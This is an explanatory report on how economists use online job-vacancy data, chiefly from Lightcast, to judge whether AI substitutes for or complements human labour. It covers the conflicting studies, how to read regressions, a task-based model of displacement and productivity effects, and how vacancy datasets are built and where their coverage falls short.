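# Measuring whether AI substitutes for or complements human labour with online job-vacancy data

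## What is being measured, and why look at job vacancies?

Online job-vacancy data are records of the job advertisements that employers publish on the internet. Economists collect millions of these records to study what kinds of labour employers want and to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) replaces workers or raises the demand for them. In this report, a vacancy is one job that an employer advertises online. Most studies of the United States get their data from one company, Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies.

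Researchers using largely the same American records have reached seemingly incompatible conclusions. Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues' *Complement or substitute?* (2024) examined about 30 million vacancies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand and reported that employers who take up AI ask more often for human skills such as analytical thinking and resilience. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), Liu, Wang and Yu used 285 million US vacancies and reported that, after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, vacancies in the occupations they judged easiest for AI to replace fell by an average of 12% relative to other occupations. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), by three Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, found little sign of any decline distinctly due to AI. Dodini and Smith's *Job postings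 show early signs of AI automation impact*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, concluded that AI was reducing demand, although it also used Lightcast vacancies and, like the New York study, scored occupations with a measure from the AI company Anthropic.

Part of this conflict goes away once one knows what each team counted. Part of it doesn't.

### Tasks, skills, exposure and adoption

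A task is a unit of work that produces something. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that the same people usually do, and a skill is a capability that a worker uses to do them. For example, a customer service agent at a phone company answers routine questions about bills, finds the customer's account, writes up each call, calms angry people and decides whether a refund is fair. These tasks require patience, clear speech and some familiarity with the billing software. If a machine starts writing up the calls, the agent no longer does that task but still has the same skills.

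AI substitutes for human labour when it does work that people did, so that the work needs less human labour. For example, a chatbot that answers billing questions replaces the time a customer service agent would have spent on them. AI complements human labour when it makes that labour more valuable, so that employers want more of it or pay more for it. If software shows an agent the customer's whole history during a call, an agent who is good at settling disputes can settle more of them in a day, and the company has a reason to hire such people or pay them better. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives self-checkout machines that replace cashiers as an example of a substitute and autopilots that work alongside pilots as an example of a complement. The same product can both replace some of a customer service agent's work and make the rest more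 valuable. A company that saves money on routine calls may also open a support line it could not afford before and need more agents to run it.

AI exposure is a score for how much of a job's work AI could do, or for how much people already use AI to do it. Customer service agents may well score high, since much of their job is understanding and producing language. The score does not show whether agents gain or lose. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared many such scores and concluded that this remains unclear. The New York Fed's economists give a reason in Liberty Street Economics: one task that AI cannot do may be enough to keep a whole occupation from being automated. Significantly more firms in their district reported retraining workers in exposed occupations than reported cutting back on hiring. Liu and colleagues try to get around the ambiguity by adding a second score, for how easily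 AI could replace the worker, and comparing occupations that differ on it but are about equally exposed to AI.

AI adoption is an employer's actual use of AI. Two phone companies with the same mix of occupations have the same exposure, even if only one of them has bought a chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues calculated the exposure of American workplaces from the occupations they advertised for in 2010–12, before the main surge in AI hiring, and found that the more exposed workplaces went on to hire less. Tania Babina and colleagues had found that firms that invested in AI grew faster than other firms. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because one study measured exposure and the other adoption. That is possible, but the firms that invested in AI also had more cash to begin with, so AI may not have caused their growth.

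### AI for specialists and AI for everyone

Until late 2022, AI at work mostly meant machine learning: programs that find patterns in data, which specialists built for one purpose at a time, such as recognising speech or recommending products. An employer who wanted such a system often advertised for people to build and maintain it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treated AI vacancies, meaning those that ask for at least one skill on a list of AI skills, as a sign that a workplace was adopting AI. Their list included machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and thirty other skills. This measure misses companies that brought in outside specialists, so the team accepts that it may understate the use of AI.

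Generative AI produces text, code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. A customer service agent can use it on the first day without the employer hiring anyone to make that possible, so it can spread through a company that never mentions AI in its job advertisements. Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market* (2025) reports that vacancies listing generative AI skills rose from 55 in January 2021 to nearly 10,000 by May 2025. That is still only about one in 300 US vacancies, based on the total Liu and colleagues used, which works out at roughly three million a month. AI use is far more common. In a survey that Dodini and Smith cite, two-thirds of Texas firms reported using AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier.

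Mäkelä and colleagues account for the change by separating "AI-creators", such as data scientists and machine-learning engineers, from "AI-users" in management, finance, sales and office work. They expect generative AI to alter the users' jobs more, because the creators were already working with AI. A study of vacancies from January 2018 to December 2023 covers 59 months before ChatGPT and 13 after it, so an average over the whole period mostly reflects the older kind of AI.

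### Why vacancies

Vacancy data are plentiful and timely. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) uses 368 million vacancies from 2016 to 2025, enough to compare occupations within the same city, industry and month. Lightcast gathers advertisements from more than 220,000 job boards and company sites, and Dodini and Smith note that researchers can use them to follow demand for a single occupation nearly in real time.

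Vacancies can fall early when employers cut back. A phone company that needs fewer agents can start by not advertising the posts of those who leave, without dismissing anyone. The number of people at work hardly changes at first, and the loss falls on people looking for a job. In economists' terms, vacancies are a flow and employment is a stock, and a flow can change direction long before the stock does.

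Vacancy data are also useful because they include the text of the advertisements. A payroll record for a customer service agent shows the employer and the wage, while an advertisement for the same job describes the duties, lists the skills the employer wants and sometimes gives the pay. A researcher can therefore see the month in which a company first asked its agents to supervise a chatbot.

However, a vacancy shows only that an employer wants to hire, and the employer may end up hiring nobody. Mäkelä and colleagues state their assumption, shared by most of the field, that job adverts reflect what employers want. The Lightcast data also underrepresent farming, construction and personal services, because employers in those sectors advertise less online.

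### Number, skills and pay

Researchers can measure three different outcomes from the same job advertisements: the number of vacancies, the skills employers ask for, and the pay they offer.

Suppose the phone company advertised for 100 agents last year and asked for resilience in 40 of the advertisements. This year it advertises for 80 agents and again asks for resilience in 40. Vacancies have fallen by a fifth, while the share asking for resilience has risen from 40% to 50%. A researcher could truthfully report both that the company wants fewer agents and that human skills have become more prominent in its hiring, although it is looking for as many resilient people as before. Mäkelä and colleagues studied skills, largely as shares of this kind, while Liu and colleagues studied numbers, so both findings can be true.

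Pay is the outcome closest to the idea of complementarity, since an employer who finds a skill more valuable has a reason to pay more for it. It also has the patchiest data, because many employers leave pay out of the advertisement. Those who include it are stating an offer, which may differ from what the person hired earns. In AI vacancies, Mäkelä and colleagues could confidently detect a pay premium for only one of their seven groups of complementary skills, which was a 5% premium for resilience.

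This does nothing to reconcile the New York and Dallas economists, who both counted vacancies. Their disagreement is about which comparison to trust.

### How to read a regression

Nearly every figure in this literature comes from a regression, a method for summarising how the average of one quantity differs with another. Angrist and Pischke's textbook chapter *Making Regression Make Sense* gives the example that people with one more year of schooling earn about 10% more on average. That 10% is the coefficient, the difference in the average outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in the other quantity. It may or may not be the causal effect of schooling on pay, because people are not randomly assigned their schooling. The same caution applies to AI, which is not randomly assigned to occupations.

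Acemoglu and colleagues, for example, compared about a million workplaces, each made up of one firm's vacancies in one local labour market. They related the growth in each workplace's AI vacancies between 2010–12 and 2016–18 to its exposure and found a coefficient of 15.96. This means AI vacancies grew by roughly 16% more in a workplace that was one standard deviation more exposed. A standard deviation is a common measure of spread, and here it is about the difference in exposure between finance and mining.

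A control variable is something the researcher holds constant while making a comparison. Big firms in big cities might post more AI vacancies for reasons unrelated to exposure. When the team compared only workplaces of firms of similar size in the same local labour market, the coefficient fell to 13.82. When they also compared only within an industry, it fell to 9.19, so more than two-fifths of the original figure reflected differences in firm size, location and industry. Controls can also remove useful information. Banks are exposed to AI partly because they are banks, and comparing them only with other banks ignores that part of their exposure.

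**Fixed effects** are a blunter kind of control. They give every unit, such as a firm or an occupation, its own baseline, which removes all lasting differences between units, including those nobody has measured. For example, employers always advertise for more customer service agents than actuaries, so fixed effects for occupations compare each occupation's vacancies with its own usual level. Acemoglu and colleagues used fixed effects for firms, which meant comparing workplaces within the same firm, and got an estimate of 16.53, close to their original one. The link is therefore unlikely to exist only because some firms are keener on technology than others.

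Cunningham warns in *Causal Panel Designs* that fixed effects do not remove differences that change over time. They also do not solve reverse causality. A phone company in a boom may buy AI and advertise for agents in the same year because of the boom. Another may turn to AI because it cannot fill its posts. The New York Fed's economists ran into the problem of differences that change over time. They used fixed effects for occupations, allowed for economy-wide swings in hiring, and ran an event study, which traced the gap between more and less exposed occupations quarter by quarter. They report in Liberty Street Economics that the gap began to open before 2022. Fixed effects could not have removed that drift, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed it to ChatGPT.

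**Statistical significance.** Every coefficient has a margin of error. The 15.96 above has a standard error of 1.73, so a range of about two standard errors either way runs from 12.5 to 19.4. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, published for the American Statistical Association, defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually assumes there is no effect. The statement warns that significance is a poor guide to an effect's size or importance, because any effect, however tiny, can be significant if the sample is large enough. A result that isn't significant is also only weak evidence that there is no effect. Acemoglu and colleagues detected no effect of AI on employment in whole industries or occupations,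 which they interpreted as the effect still being too small to detect relative to the size of the US labour market.

Many researchers report changes in **log points**, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. On this scale, a fall from 1,000 vacancies to 900 and a fall from 100 to 90 are the same size. Small changes in log points are close to percentage changes. For example, Cerina and colleagues report that vacancies in the most exposed occupations fell by 9 log points, or about 8.6%. Larger changes differ more from percentages. Palmer (2011), in *Interpretation of β in log-linear models*, calculates that a rise of 30 log points is 35% and a fall of 30 is 26%. The exact proportional change is *e*^*b* − 1, where *b* is the coefficient written as a decimal (0.30 for 30 log points).

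Two coefficients expressed as percentages may still not be comparable, because each is a difference per unit of something. The 12% from Liu and colleagues is the gap between occupations above and below the median of their substitution score. The 8.6% from Cerina and colleagues is the gap between the most exposed quarter of occupations and the rest. Dodini and Smith found a fall of about 8% in Texas by early 2025, associated with a difference of ten percentage points in the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate. For medical records technicians, one of their examples, the entire share is a little under 5%.

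## If AI can do part of a job, should employers advertise more or fewer posts?

Economic theory allows for either. Acemoglu and colleagues used a small mathematical model of a workplace to work out when AI would increase hiring and when it would reduce it, and based their regressions on the result.

### A workplace as a set of tasks

In the model, a workplace produces its output by combining tasks, and each task has a weight that reflects its importance. The weights add up to one. Suppose the phone company's call centre has two tasks: answering routine questions, with a weight of 0.20, and everything else, with a weight of 0.80. Its output is then

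output = *A* × (routine answers)^0.20 × (everything else)^0.80

where *A* is the call centre's general productivity. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. It has a convenient property, which is that the company always spends 20% of its costs on routine answers. If answering becomes 10% cheaper, the company provides about 10% more of it, and the bill stays the same share of the total.

People, algorithms or both can do each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily an employer can swap one for the other. It is the percentage by which the ratio of algorithms to human labour rises when algorithms become 1% cheaper relative to people. For their main results, Acemoglu and colleagues set σ to infinity, so that the two are interchangeable within a task and the employer uses whichever is cheaper. They also assume that employers need in-house specialists to run AI software,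 in fixed proportion to the software. A workplace that adopts AI therefore hires specialists, and "non-AI employment" means everyone else.

Exposure is the share of a workplace's labour spent on tasks that AI can now do more cheaply than people. If a call centre's agents spend a fifth of their time on routine questions that a chatbot can now answer for less, the call centre's exposure is 0.20.

### Displacement and productivity

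With these ingredients the team derives a short formula:

percentage change in non-AI employment = exposure × (−1 + (ε·ρ − 1)·π)

The cost saving, π, is the average percentage saved by using AI instead of people for the tasks it takes over. The pass-through rate, ρ, is the percentage change in the company's price when its costs change by 1%. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

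The −1 is the displacement effect. If AI takes over a fifth of the work and nothing else changes, the company needs a fifth fewer agents.

The rest of the bracket is the productivity effect. AI lowers the cost of a unit of output by exposure × π. The price falls by ρ times that amount, and customers respond by buying more, so sales rise by ε times the fall in price. The company's total spending changes by the rise in sales minus the fall in unit cost, which is why there is a "− 1" next to ε·ρ. When this total grows, the company needs more people for the remaining human tasks, because those tasks keep their fixed weights in the total and the wage has not changed.

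With an exposure of 0.20, a cost saving of 30% and full pass-through (ρ = 1), unit cost and price both fall by 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. If ε is 3, sales rise by 18% and total spending by 12%. The chatbot now does 20% of the work, so the company needs 8% fewer agents (12% − 20%). If ε is 5, sales rise by 30% and spending by 24%, and the company needs 4% more agents.

In both cases AI has completely replaced people at answering routine questions, and no agent has become better at anything. The company whose customers respond more strongly gets more business, and it needs people for the four-fifths of the work that the chatbot can't do. So a rise in vacancies does not prove that AI complements labour.

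Employment rises only when (ε·ρ − 1)·π is greater than 1. In both their October 2021 draft and the published article, Acemoglu and colleagues mistakenly write that the productivity effect dominates when this term exceeds −1, which contradicts their own equation. When ε is 3, for example, the term is 0.6, but employment still falls by 8%. The error is only in the wording, so it does not affect their regressions.

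The other two quantities matter as much as the elasticity. All the cases below have an exposure of 0.20.

| Demand elasticity (ε) | Pass-through (ρ) | Cost saving (π) | Change in non-AI employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30% | −8% |
| 5 | 1 | 30% | +4% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 30% | −11% |
| 5 | 1 | 5% | −16% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% | +4% |

If a company keeps half of the saving as profit instead of lowering its price, it cuts jobs where it would otherwise have added them. A mediocre technology is worse for hiring than an excellent one, because it displaces just as many people but barely lowers the price. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, similarly expect automation in general to reduce labour demand most when the workers it replaces were low-paid and the machine is only slightly better.

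With a 30% saving and full pass-through, employment rises only if ε is above 4.33, which is in the middle of the range economists consider normal. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a model of why job losses from AI may come before job creation, uses benchmark values of 4 and 6, which correspond to firms that charge 33% and 20% above cost. At 4 the call centre would shrink its staff by 2%, and at 6 it would add 10%, so theory and ordinary assumptions don't settle whether employment rises or falls.

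The formula is also an approximation that works best for small changes, and a fifth of the work is not a small change. Treating the 30% saving as 30 log points and calculating the same two cases exactly gives employment changes of −9.8% and +1.7%, instead of −8% and +4%, and raises the elasticity at which employment starts to grow to about 4.7.

### From employment to vacancies

The formula describes how many people a workplace employs, but researchers see how many posts it advertises. A small percentage change in employment can cause a much larger temporary change in vacancies. Suppose the call centre has 1,000 agents and 300 leave each year, so it normally advertises 300 posts. To shrink by 8%, it needs 80 fewer agents, which it can achieve in one year by advertising 220 posts. Vacancies fall by 27% that year and then settle at 276, 8% below where they started. To grow by 4% instead, it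 would advertise 340 posts, a temporary rise of 13%. A study of the adjustment year will therefore find a much larger effect than a study of later years, even though the change in employment is the same.

In a simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), where AI workers compete with people for posts, much of the job loss also came from reduced hiring. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounted for about 60% of the lost jobs and layoffs for the rest. Unemployment rose by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8.

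### One company or the whole industry

The ε in the formula applies to a single workplace whose rivals don't change their prices. A phone company that cuts its price alone wins customers from its rivals, so its sales respond strongly. If every phone company buys the same chatbot, they all cut prices together and none wins customers from the others. Sales then grow only by as much as people want more phone service. If a 1% cut in everyone's price raises total sales by 0.5%, applying the formula to the whole industry, with the same exposure and saving as before, gives a 23% fall in employment.

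A study that compares firms could therefore correctly find that those using AI advertise more, even while vacancies across the industry fall. The difference also makes it risky to forecast an occupation's future from its exposure to AI. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* calls exposure alone "too blunt" for this purpose and combines it with demand elasticity and how far the work needs a human.

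### When AI makes people more valuable

So far we have assumed that AI replaces people in the tasks it can do. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two ways it could complement people in those same tasks.

One is an elasticity of substitution below 1. An agent who settles a dispute needs the customer's history, and the software that retrieves the history can't settle the dispute. Suppose disputes account for 20% of the call centre's costs, with 14 percentage points going on agents' pay and 6 on software, and each dispute needs a fixed amount of both. If the software becomes almost free, the cost of a dispute falls by roughly 30% and the company's unit cost by 6%, the same saving as in the chatbot example. With ε at 3, total spending again rises by 12%. This time no work has moved from people to machines, and the company handles many more disputes, each of which needs an agent. By the same kind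 of approximation as before, the number of agents rises by about 16%, whereas it fell by 8% with the chatbot.

The dividing line for σ is 1 because spending shares are fixed. When AI makes disputes 10% cheaper to handle, the company spends the same amount on them and handles about 10% more. Total agent time on disputes then rises only if the time per dispute falls by less than 10%, which happens when σ is below 1. If σ is 2, the time per dispute falls by about 20%, so total agent time falls even though agents still work on every dispute alongside the software.

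The other way is for the exposed task to become more important. If better records let agents keep customers who would otherwise have cancelled their contracts, the weight of disputes in the company's output might rise from 0.20 to 0.25, and the company would spend a quarter more on disputes. This helps agents only if they still do some of that work. Since the weights add up to one, the extra money comes out of other tasks unless the company also sells more.

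More hiring would fit either kind of complementarity, but it would also fit full replacement with a large productivity effect. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a fall in hiring, or no change, is more informative because it is evidence against both complementarity and a large productivity effect. They therefore interpret the fall they found at exposed workplaces as a sign that AI was mostly replacing tasks, with modest productivity gains. They allow that the gains may have been larger but that firms may have passed too little of them on to customers.

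Even a fall in advertised posts isn't conclusive evidence that AI substitutes for labour. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. A new tool lets each of them make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs, although the tool made each of them more productive. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the same point more generally, that technology that makes workers more efficient can reduce employment when firms have little room to expand their output.

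### What happens to the rest of the job

The model treats the human work in a workplace as one pool, but real agents do several tasks and can move their time between them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its model. A chatbot that is moderately good at everything an agent does reduces demand for agents, whereas a system that only files expense reports frees its users to do more of their other tasks, so demand for them can rise. Demand can therefore change differently in two occupations with the same average exposure, depending on whether AI affects all of their tasks a little or a few of them a lot. Firms that become more productive also hire more people generally, so the paper calls the overall effect on an exposed occupation "highly ambiguous".

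Imas explains a related model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which the value of a worker's output is the qualities of the worker's tasks multiplied together. Suppose an agent divides each hour between talking to customers and writing up the calls, and achieves a quality of ½ at both, so that output is ½ × ½, or ¼. If software takes over the write-ups, the agent can spend the whole hour on customers, and quality there rises to 1. Output is then higher than before if the software's quality is above ¼, which is half the agent's earlier quality on write-ups. Whether the company then wants more agents depends again on how many more calls its customers will make.

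It also matters which tasks AI takes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, studied 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, including two that computers changed a great deal. Software took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that needed training. Their wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%. Computers took over the harder parts of inventory clerks' work, such as calculating prices, and left them with counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%. Autor and Thompson explain this through the supply of workers, since fewer people qualify for a job that requires more expertise. They found the same pattern across occupations, and they distinguish it from the effect of simply losing tasks, which lowers employment. They also acknowledge another possible explanation for the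 accounting clerks, that productivity rose until customers wanted no more of what the clerks produced.

This mechanism complicates vacancy research. A company that needs workers who are harder to find may advertise as often as before, or more often, because it can't fill its posts. Employment would then fall while vacancies held steady or rose.

Finally, technology can create tasks that nobody did before, such as supervising the chatbot. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting rise in labour demand the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) examine five kinds of technological change in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* and conclude that only creating new tasks is unambiguously good for workers.

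### What each mechanism predicts

Pay is the hardest of the three outcomes to predict. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each workplace is too small to affect wages, so the pay it offers does not change. Pay changes only when many employers want more or less of the same labour at once. How much of the change in demand then affects wages rather than jobs depends on how many workers are available. The table combines the model's predictions for vacancies and skills with what the other theories imply for pay.

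| Mechanism | Number of non-AI vacancies | Skills employers ask for | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over tasks and sales grow little | Fewer | Fewer requests for skills used in those tasks | Lower if many employers cut back |
| AI takes over tasks and sales grow a lot | More | Fewer requests for skills used in those tasks, more for the rest | Higher if many employers expand |
| AI makes people more useful in the tasks it affects | More, if customers respond to lower prices | More requests for skills used in those tasks | Higher for those skills if they are scarce |
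| AI takes over an occupation's easier tasks | Unclear; employment falls | More expert skills | Higher |
| AI takes over an occupation's expert tasks | More | Fewer expert skills | Lower |
| AI creates new tasks | More | New skills appear | Higher, unless workers are plentiful |

Vacancies can rise under five of these six mechanisms, including one in which AI replaces people outright and one in which it makes their expertise worthless. Pay can rise when AI complements workers, but it can also rise while an occupation shrinks, as it did for accounting clerks.

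The skills listed in vacancies are the most promising way to distinguish complementarity from replacement accompanied by growing sales, because the two should move demand for the skills used in exposed tasks in opposite directions. But they can also mislead. When the chatbot takes over routine questions, the share of vacancies that mention settling disputes will rise simply because the routine work has gone from the advertisements. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect employers to start asking for skills in working with algorithms when AI is replacing people elsewhere in the same workplace, so a request for such skills is consistent with either replacement or complementarity.

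Totals for a whole occupation are even harder to interpret. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of employment by occupation, notes that a single coefficient combines the effects of substitution, output growth, the supply of workers, changes in who does the job and changes in its tasks, so it does not use the coefficient to estimate σ. To improve on this with vacancy data, a researcher would need to follow the same employers over time, count the vacancies that ask for the exposed skill rather than measure their share, and check whether the pay offered for that skill rises.

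## How are vacancy datasets made, and which jobs do they miss?

Each of those three steps depends on software that turns job advertisements into columns of data. The software can record the wrong employer, skills or pay, and it cannot capture jobs that nobody advertised online.

### From advertisement to data

Suppose the phone company advertises for a customer service agent on its careers page, and several job boards copy the advertisement. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company collects advertisements for its vacancy data using programs called spiders, which visit websites and store the details of every job they find. The spiders return most often to the sites that change fastest.

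The spiders skip advertisements they have already collected from the same site. Lightcast then discards an advertisement if one with the same job title, employer and location appeared on another site in the previous 60 days. Together these steps remove up to 80% of what the spiders find, and they reduce the phone company's advertisement and its copies to one vacancy. After 60 days, Lightcast counts a repeated advertisement as a new vacancy. If a company posted the same one on different sites every day for a year, it would be counted as six vacancies.

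The rule can also undercount vacancies. If the phone company advertises for one agent in March and another in April, with the same title and city, the software may take the second advertisement for a copy of the first. The company may also hire thirty agents through a single advertisement. If it hires only fifteen that way the next year, the count stays at one. Lightcast extracts the number of openings where it can, but a plain count of vacancies doesn't include that information.

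Next the software codes the employer. It strips endings such as "Inc." from the name and usually assigns subsidiaries to their parent company. Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), in *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, found that a fifth of Burning Glass's advertisements did not name the employer, often because recruiters hide the name so that applicants can't bypass them. Studies that follow individual firms have to drop these vacancies. Lightcast records only the first city listed in an advertisement. If the phone company lists Dallas, Houston and Austin, Lightcast counts all the demand in Dallas.

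Lightcast assigns occupations to advertisements using a set of rules, and uses a machine-learning model when no rule fits. Acemoglu and colleagues report that more than 95% of vacancies get a detailed occupation code, but when Carnevale and colleagues had people check a sample of advertisements against the coded data, about 73% of the detailed occupation codes were right. According to Lightcast's *HWOL Changelog*, which covers the data it supplies for a monthly series called Help Wanted OnLine, its older coder was right over 80% of the time, and the one that replaced it in April 2024 is right close to 90% of the time.

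Random coding errors make differences between occupations look smaller than they are. For example, two occupations might start with the same number of vacancies, which then fall by 20% in one and don't change in the other. If the software assigns a tenth of each occupation's vacancies to the other, the recorded falls are 18% and 2%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. Many errors probably distort the comparison less, because they mix up similar occupations that AI affects in similar ways.

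To identify skills, the software searches the text for terms on Lightcast's own list, including abbreviations and older names. It uses the surrounding words to determine, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon's cloud service or the American Welding Society. It finds 13 skills per vacancy on average, and skills that aren't on the list don't appear in the data. The number of skills found also depends on how much employers write. If employers start drafting advertisements with generative AI and the text gets longer, the software will find more skills even if the jobs haven't changed.

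Lightcast recodes its entire history of job advertisements every month with its latest software. When it added "Generative AI Agents" to its list of skills in January 2025, it also searched all the old advertisements for that skill. This keeps the rules the same across years, which studies of trends need, but two teams that download vacancies for 2018 to 2023 at different times may get different data. Lightcast told its Help Wanted OnLine clients to expect "shifts across occupations" from its 2024 coding software, and it introduced a new skills model in November 2025.

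When an advertisement leaves something out, the software may fill in a default. Lightcast records a job as full-time and permanent unless the text indicates otherwise. It marks a job as junior or senior only if the wording is clear, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) groups all the rest as "intermediate". That group therefore includes both mid-career jobs and any job whose advertisement doesn't mention seniority. Lightcast records pay only when the employer states it, and converts hourly rates to annual ones.

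### LinkUp and Indeed

LinkUp, another supplier, has collected vacancies since 2007. It takes them only from employers' own websites and now covers 80,000 companies. This avoids most duplicates because LinkUp doesn't collect the copies on job boards, but it also misses jobs at employers with no careers page, such as a restaurant that advertises on a job board.

Indeed is a job site that also collects vacancies from elsewhere. Its research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, publishes a free daily index of vacancies relative to their level on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic. The index shows how much vacancies in a field have changed since then, but not how many there are. Indeed also uses its own job categories, which researchers have to convert to official occupations before they can apply most AI exposure scores.

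### Checking the total

The usual benchmark is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly US government survey of a sample of workplaces. Acemoglu and colleagues plotted yearly totals from Burning Glass beside those from JOLTS, after multiplying the JOLTS figures by 0.65. They took the method from Carnevale and colleagues, who had estimated that employers advertised 60% to 70% of openings online.

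That estimate comes from a rough calculation. Burning Glass recorded 1.6 million new advertisements in June 2013. Carnevale and colleagues assumed, using a ratio from another dataset, that new advertisements make up about 60% of all those active in a month, which gave an active total of about 2.7 million. JOLTS counted 3.9 million openings that month, so they put the online share at about 70%. Multiplying the Burning Glass series by a constant changes its level but not its ups and downs, so the evidence for the data is that the series moves together with JOLTS.

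Burning Glass vacancies and JOLTS openings move together, except between 2015 and 2017, when Burning Glass vacancies turned down and JOLTS openings did not. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is probably because the two sources count different things. JOLTS counts the openings that exist on the last business day of the month, while Burning Glass counts new vacancies over the whole month. This would explain the gap if vacancies were taking longer to fill. If employers advertise 3 million new openings a month and each lasts a month, about 3 million are open on any given day. If each takes 20% longer to fill, 3.6 million are open, although employers advertise no more than before. A constant factor of 0.65 can't correct for this change in the ratio of open to new vacancies.

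Changes in how vacancies were collected could also be responsible. Carnevale and colleagues warned that the number of sites Burning Glass visited varied from month to month, which made the series volatile. According to *An economic geography dataset of U.S. skill specialization, relatedness, and complexity* (2026), the company also changed its sources and how it removed duplicates between 2017 and 2018, which shifted the number of vacancies for reasons unrelated to demand. A study that starts in 2018 mostly avoids this break. Acemoglu and colleagues' comparison of 2010–12 with 2016–18 spans it, although a shift that affected all workplaces equally would not have changed their estimates.

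Some critics suspected that employers overreported openings in JOLTS after the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the survey, concluded in 2026 that the steep rise in openings from April 2020 to March 2022 came mainly from real economic changes.

### Which jobs are missing

Vacancy data can match the official total well but still match the mix of jobs poorly. JOLTS has no occupational detail, so researchers usually compare the mix of occupations in vacancy data with the mix in employment. Mäkelä and colleagues did this for their US vacancies from January 2018 to December 2023, using official employment figures for 2023. The last two columns below show how total vacancies would change if vacancies in one group fell by 20% and nothing else changed.

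| Occupational group | Share of vacancies | Share of employment | Change in raw total | Change after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8.4% | 3.3% | −1.7% | −0.7% |
| Construction | 1.7% | 4.0% | −0.3% | −0.8% |
| Food service | 4.9% | 8.6% | −1.0% | −1.7% |

Reweighting means counting each vacancy as more or less than one, so that each group's share matches the official figure. Without it, a slump in hiring programmers moves the total about two and a half times as much as it should if employment is the right benchmark, while an equally bad slump in restaurant hiring moves it little more than half as much as it should. Mäkelä and colleagues report that their data differ from official figures by only 3% on average, but the error could be larger in computing, where AI vacancies are most common.

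Employment isn't the right benchmark, though, because occupations with high turnover need more vacancies to keep the same number of workers. Suppose food-service workers leave their jobs twice as often as the average worker. In a perfect dataset, food service would then have about 17% of vacancies, not its 8.6% share of employment, and the real shortfall would be much larger than it appears in the table. Reweighting to employment would correct only part of the shortfall, and it would assume that restaurants that advertise online hire like those that don't.

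To allow for turnover, the LMI Institute compared expired vacancies from the National Labor Exchange, a US job bank, with workers' actual job changes. Healthcare practitioners and technicians accounted for 14% of the vacancies but only 5% of the job changes, probably because healthcare employers recruit heavily online. Construction was underrepresented, as it is in Lightcast. The Washington State Employment Security Department compared Burning Glass with JOLTS by industry for 2017–18 and found that the two were within three percentage points of each other for most industries. Construction was underrepresented in Burning Glass too, partly because builders hire by word of mouth.

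Online vacancy data also miss more of the jobs that require less education. Carnevale and colleagues estimated that 80% to 90% of openings for graduates were online in 2013, compared with 40% to 60% of openings for people with a high-school diploma. Both shares have probably risen since. Coverage varies less by location. Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues (2024), in *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast's data with official vacancies in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia and found that the data matched the regional distribution considerably better than the distribution by occupation or industry.

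The gaps also depend on the supplier. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) compared Indeed's vacancies with official ones in eight countries and found construction overrepresented in all of them. This may be partly because job titles are hard to match to industries. Accommodation and food was underrepresented in all eight countries, as food service is in Lightcast's data.

### When the count changes but hiring doesn't

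Acemoglu and colleagues say that Burning Glass collected from about 40,000 sites. Mäkelä and colleagues and Lightcast's *Job Postings* give 65,000, and Lightcast's longer account of its methods gives more than 220,000. These figures don't establish fivefold growth, because the largest covers the whole world and includes "historical" sources, which Lightcast may no longer visit. Most sites also supply few advertisements. When Burning Glass was visiting 15,000 sites, Carnevale and colleagues found that 501 of them supplied 91% of the advertisements. Gaining or losing a large job board, or scraping one better, therefore matters more to coverage than the number of sites.

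Lightcast's US counts rose from June 2025 because a job board returned, several specialist and state boards were added, and scraping of company recruitment systems and Indeed improved, according to its customer notice, *Lightcast Postings (US)*. Studies of AI that use data from after that month have to allow for this rise. Cerina and colleagues' data span both this change and the 2017–18 break, but they compare occupations within the same city, industry and month, which removes any effect that was equal across those occupations.

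Other revisions have been small. In November 2023 Lightcast began using better company names to find duplicates, which raised its US counts by 0.6% for 2021 and lowered them by 1.2% for the first nine months of 2023. The revision reduced the 2023 counts relative to 2021 by about 1.8%, much less than the 8% to 12% falls in vacancies that some studies attribute to AI, although some individual companies' counts changed by more.

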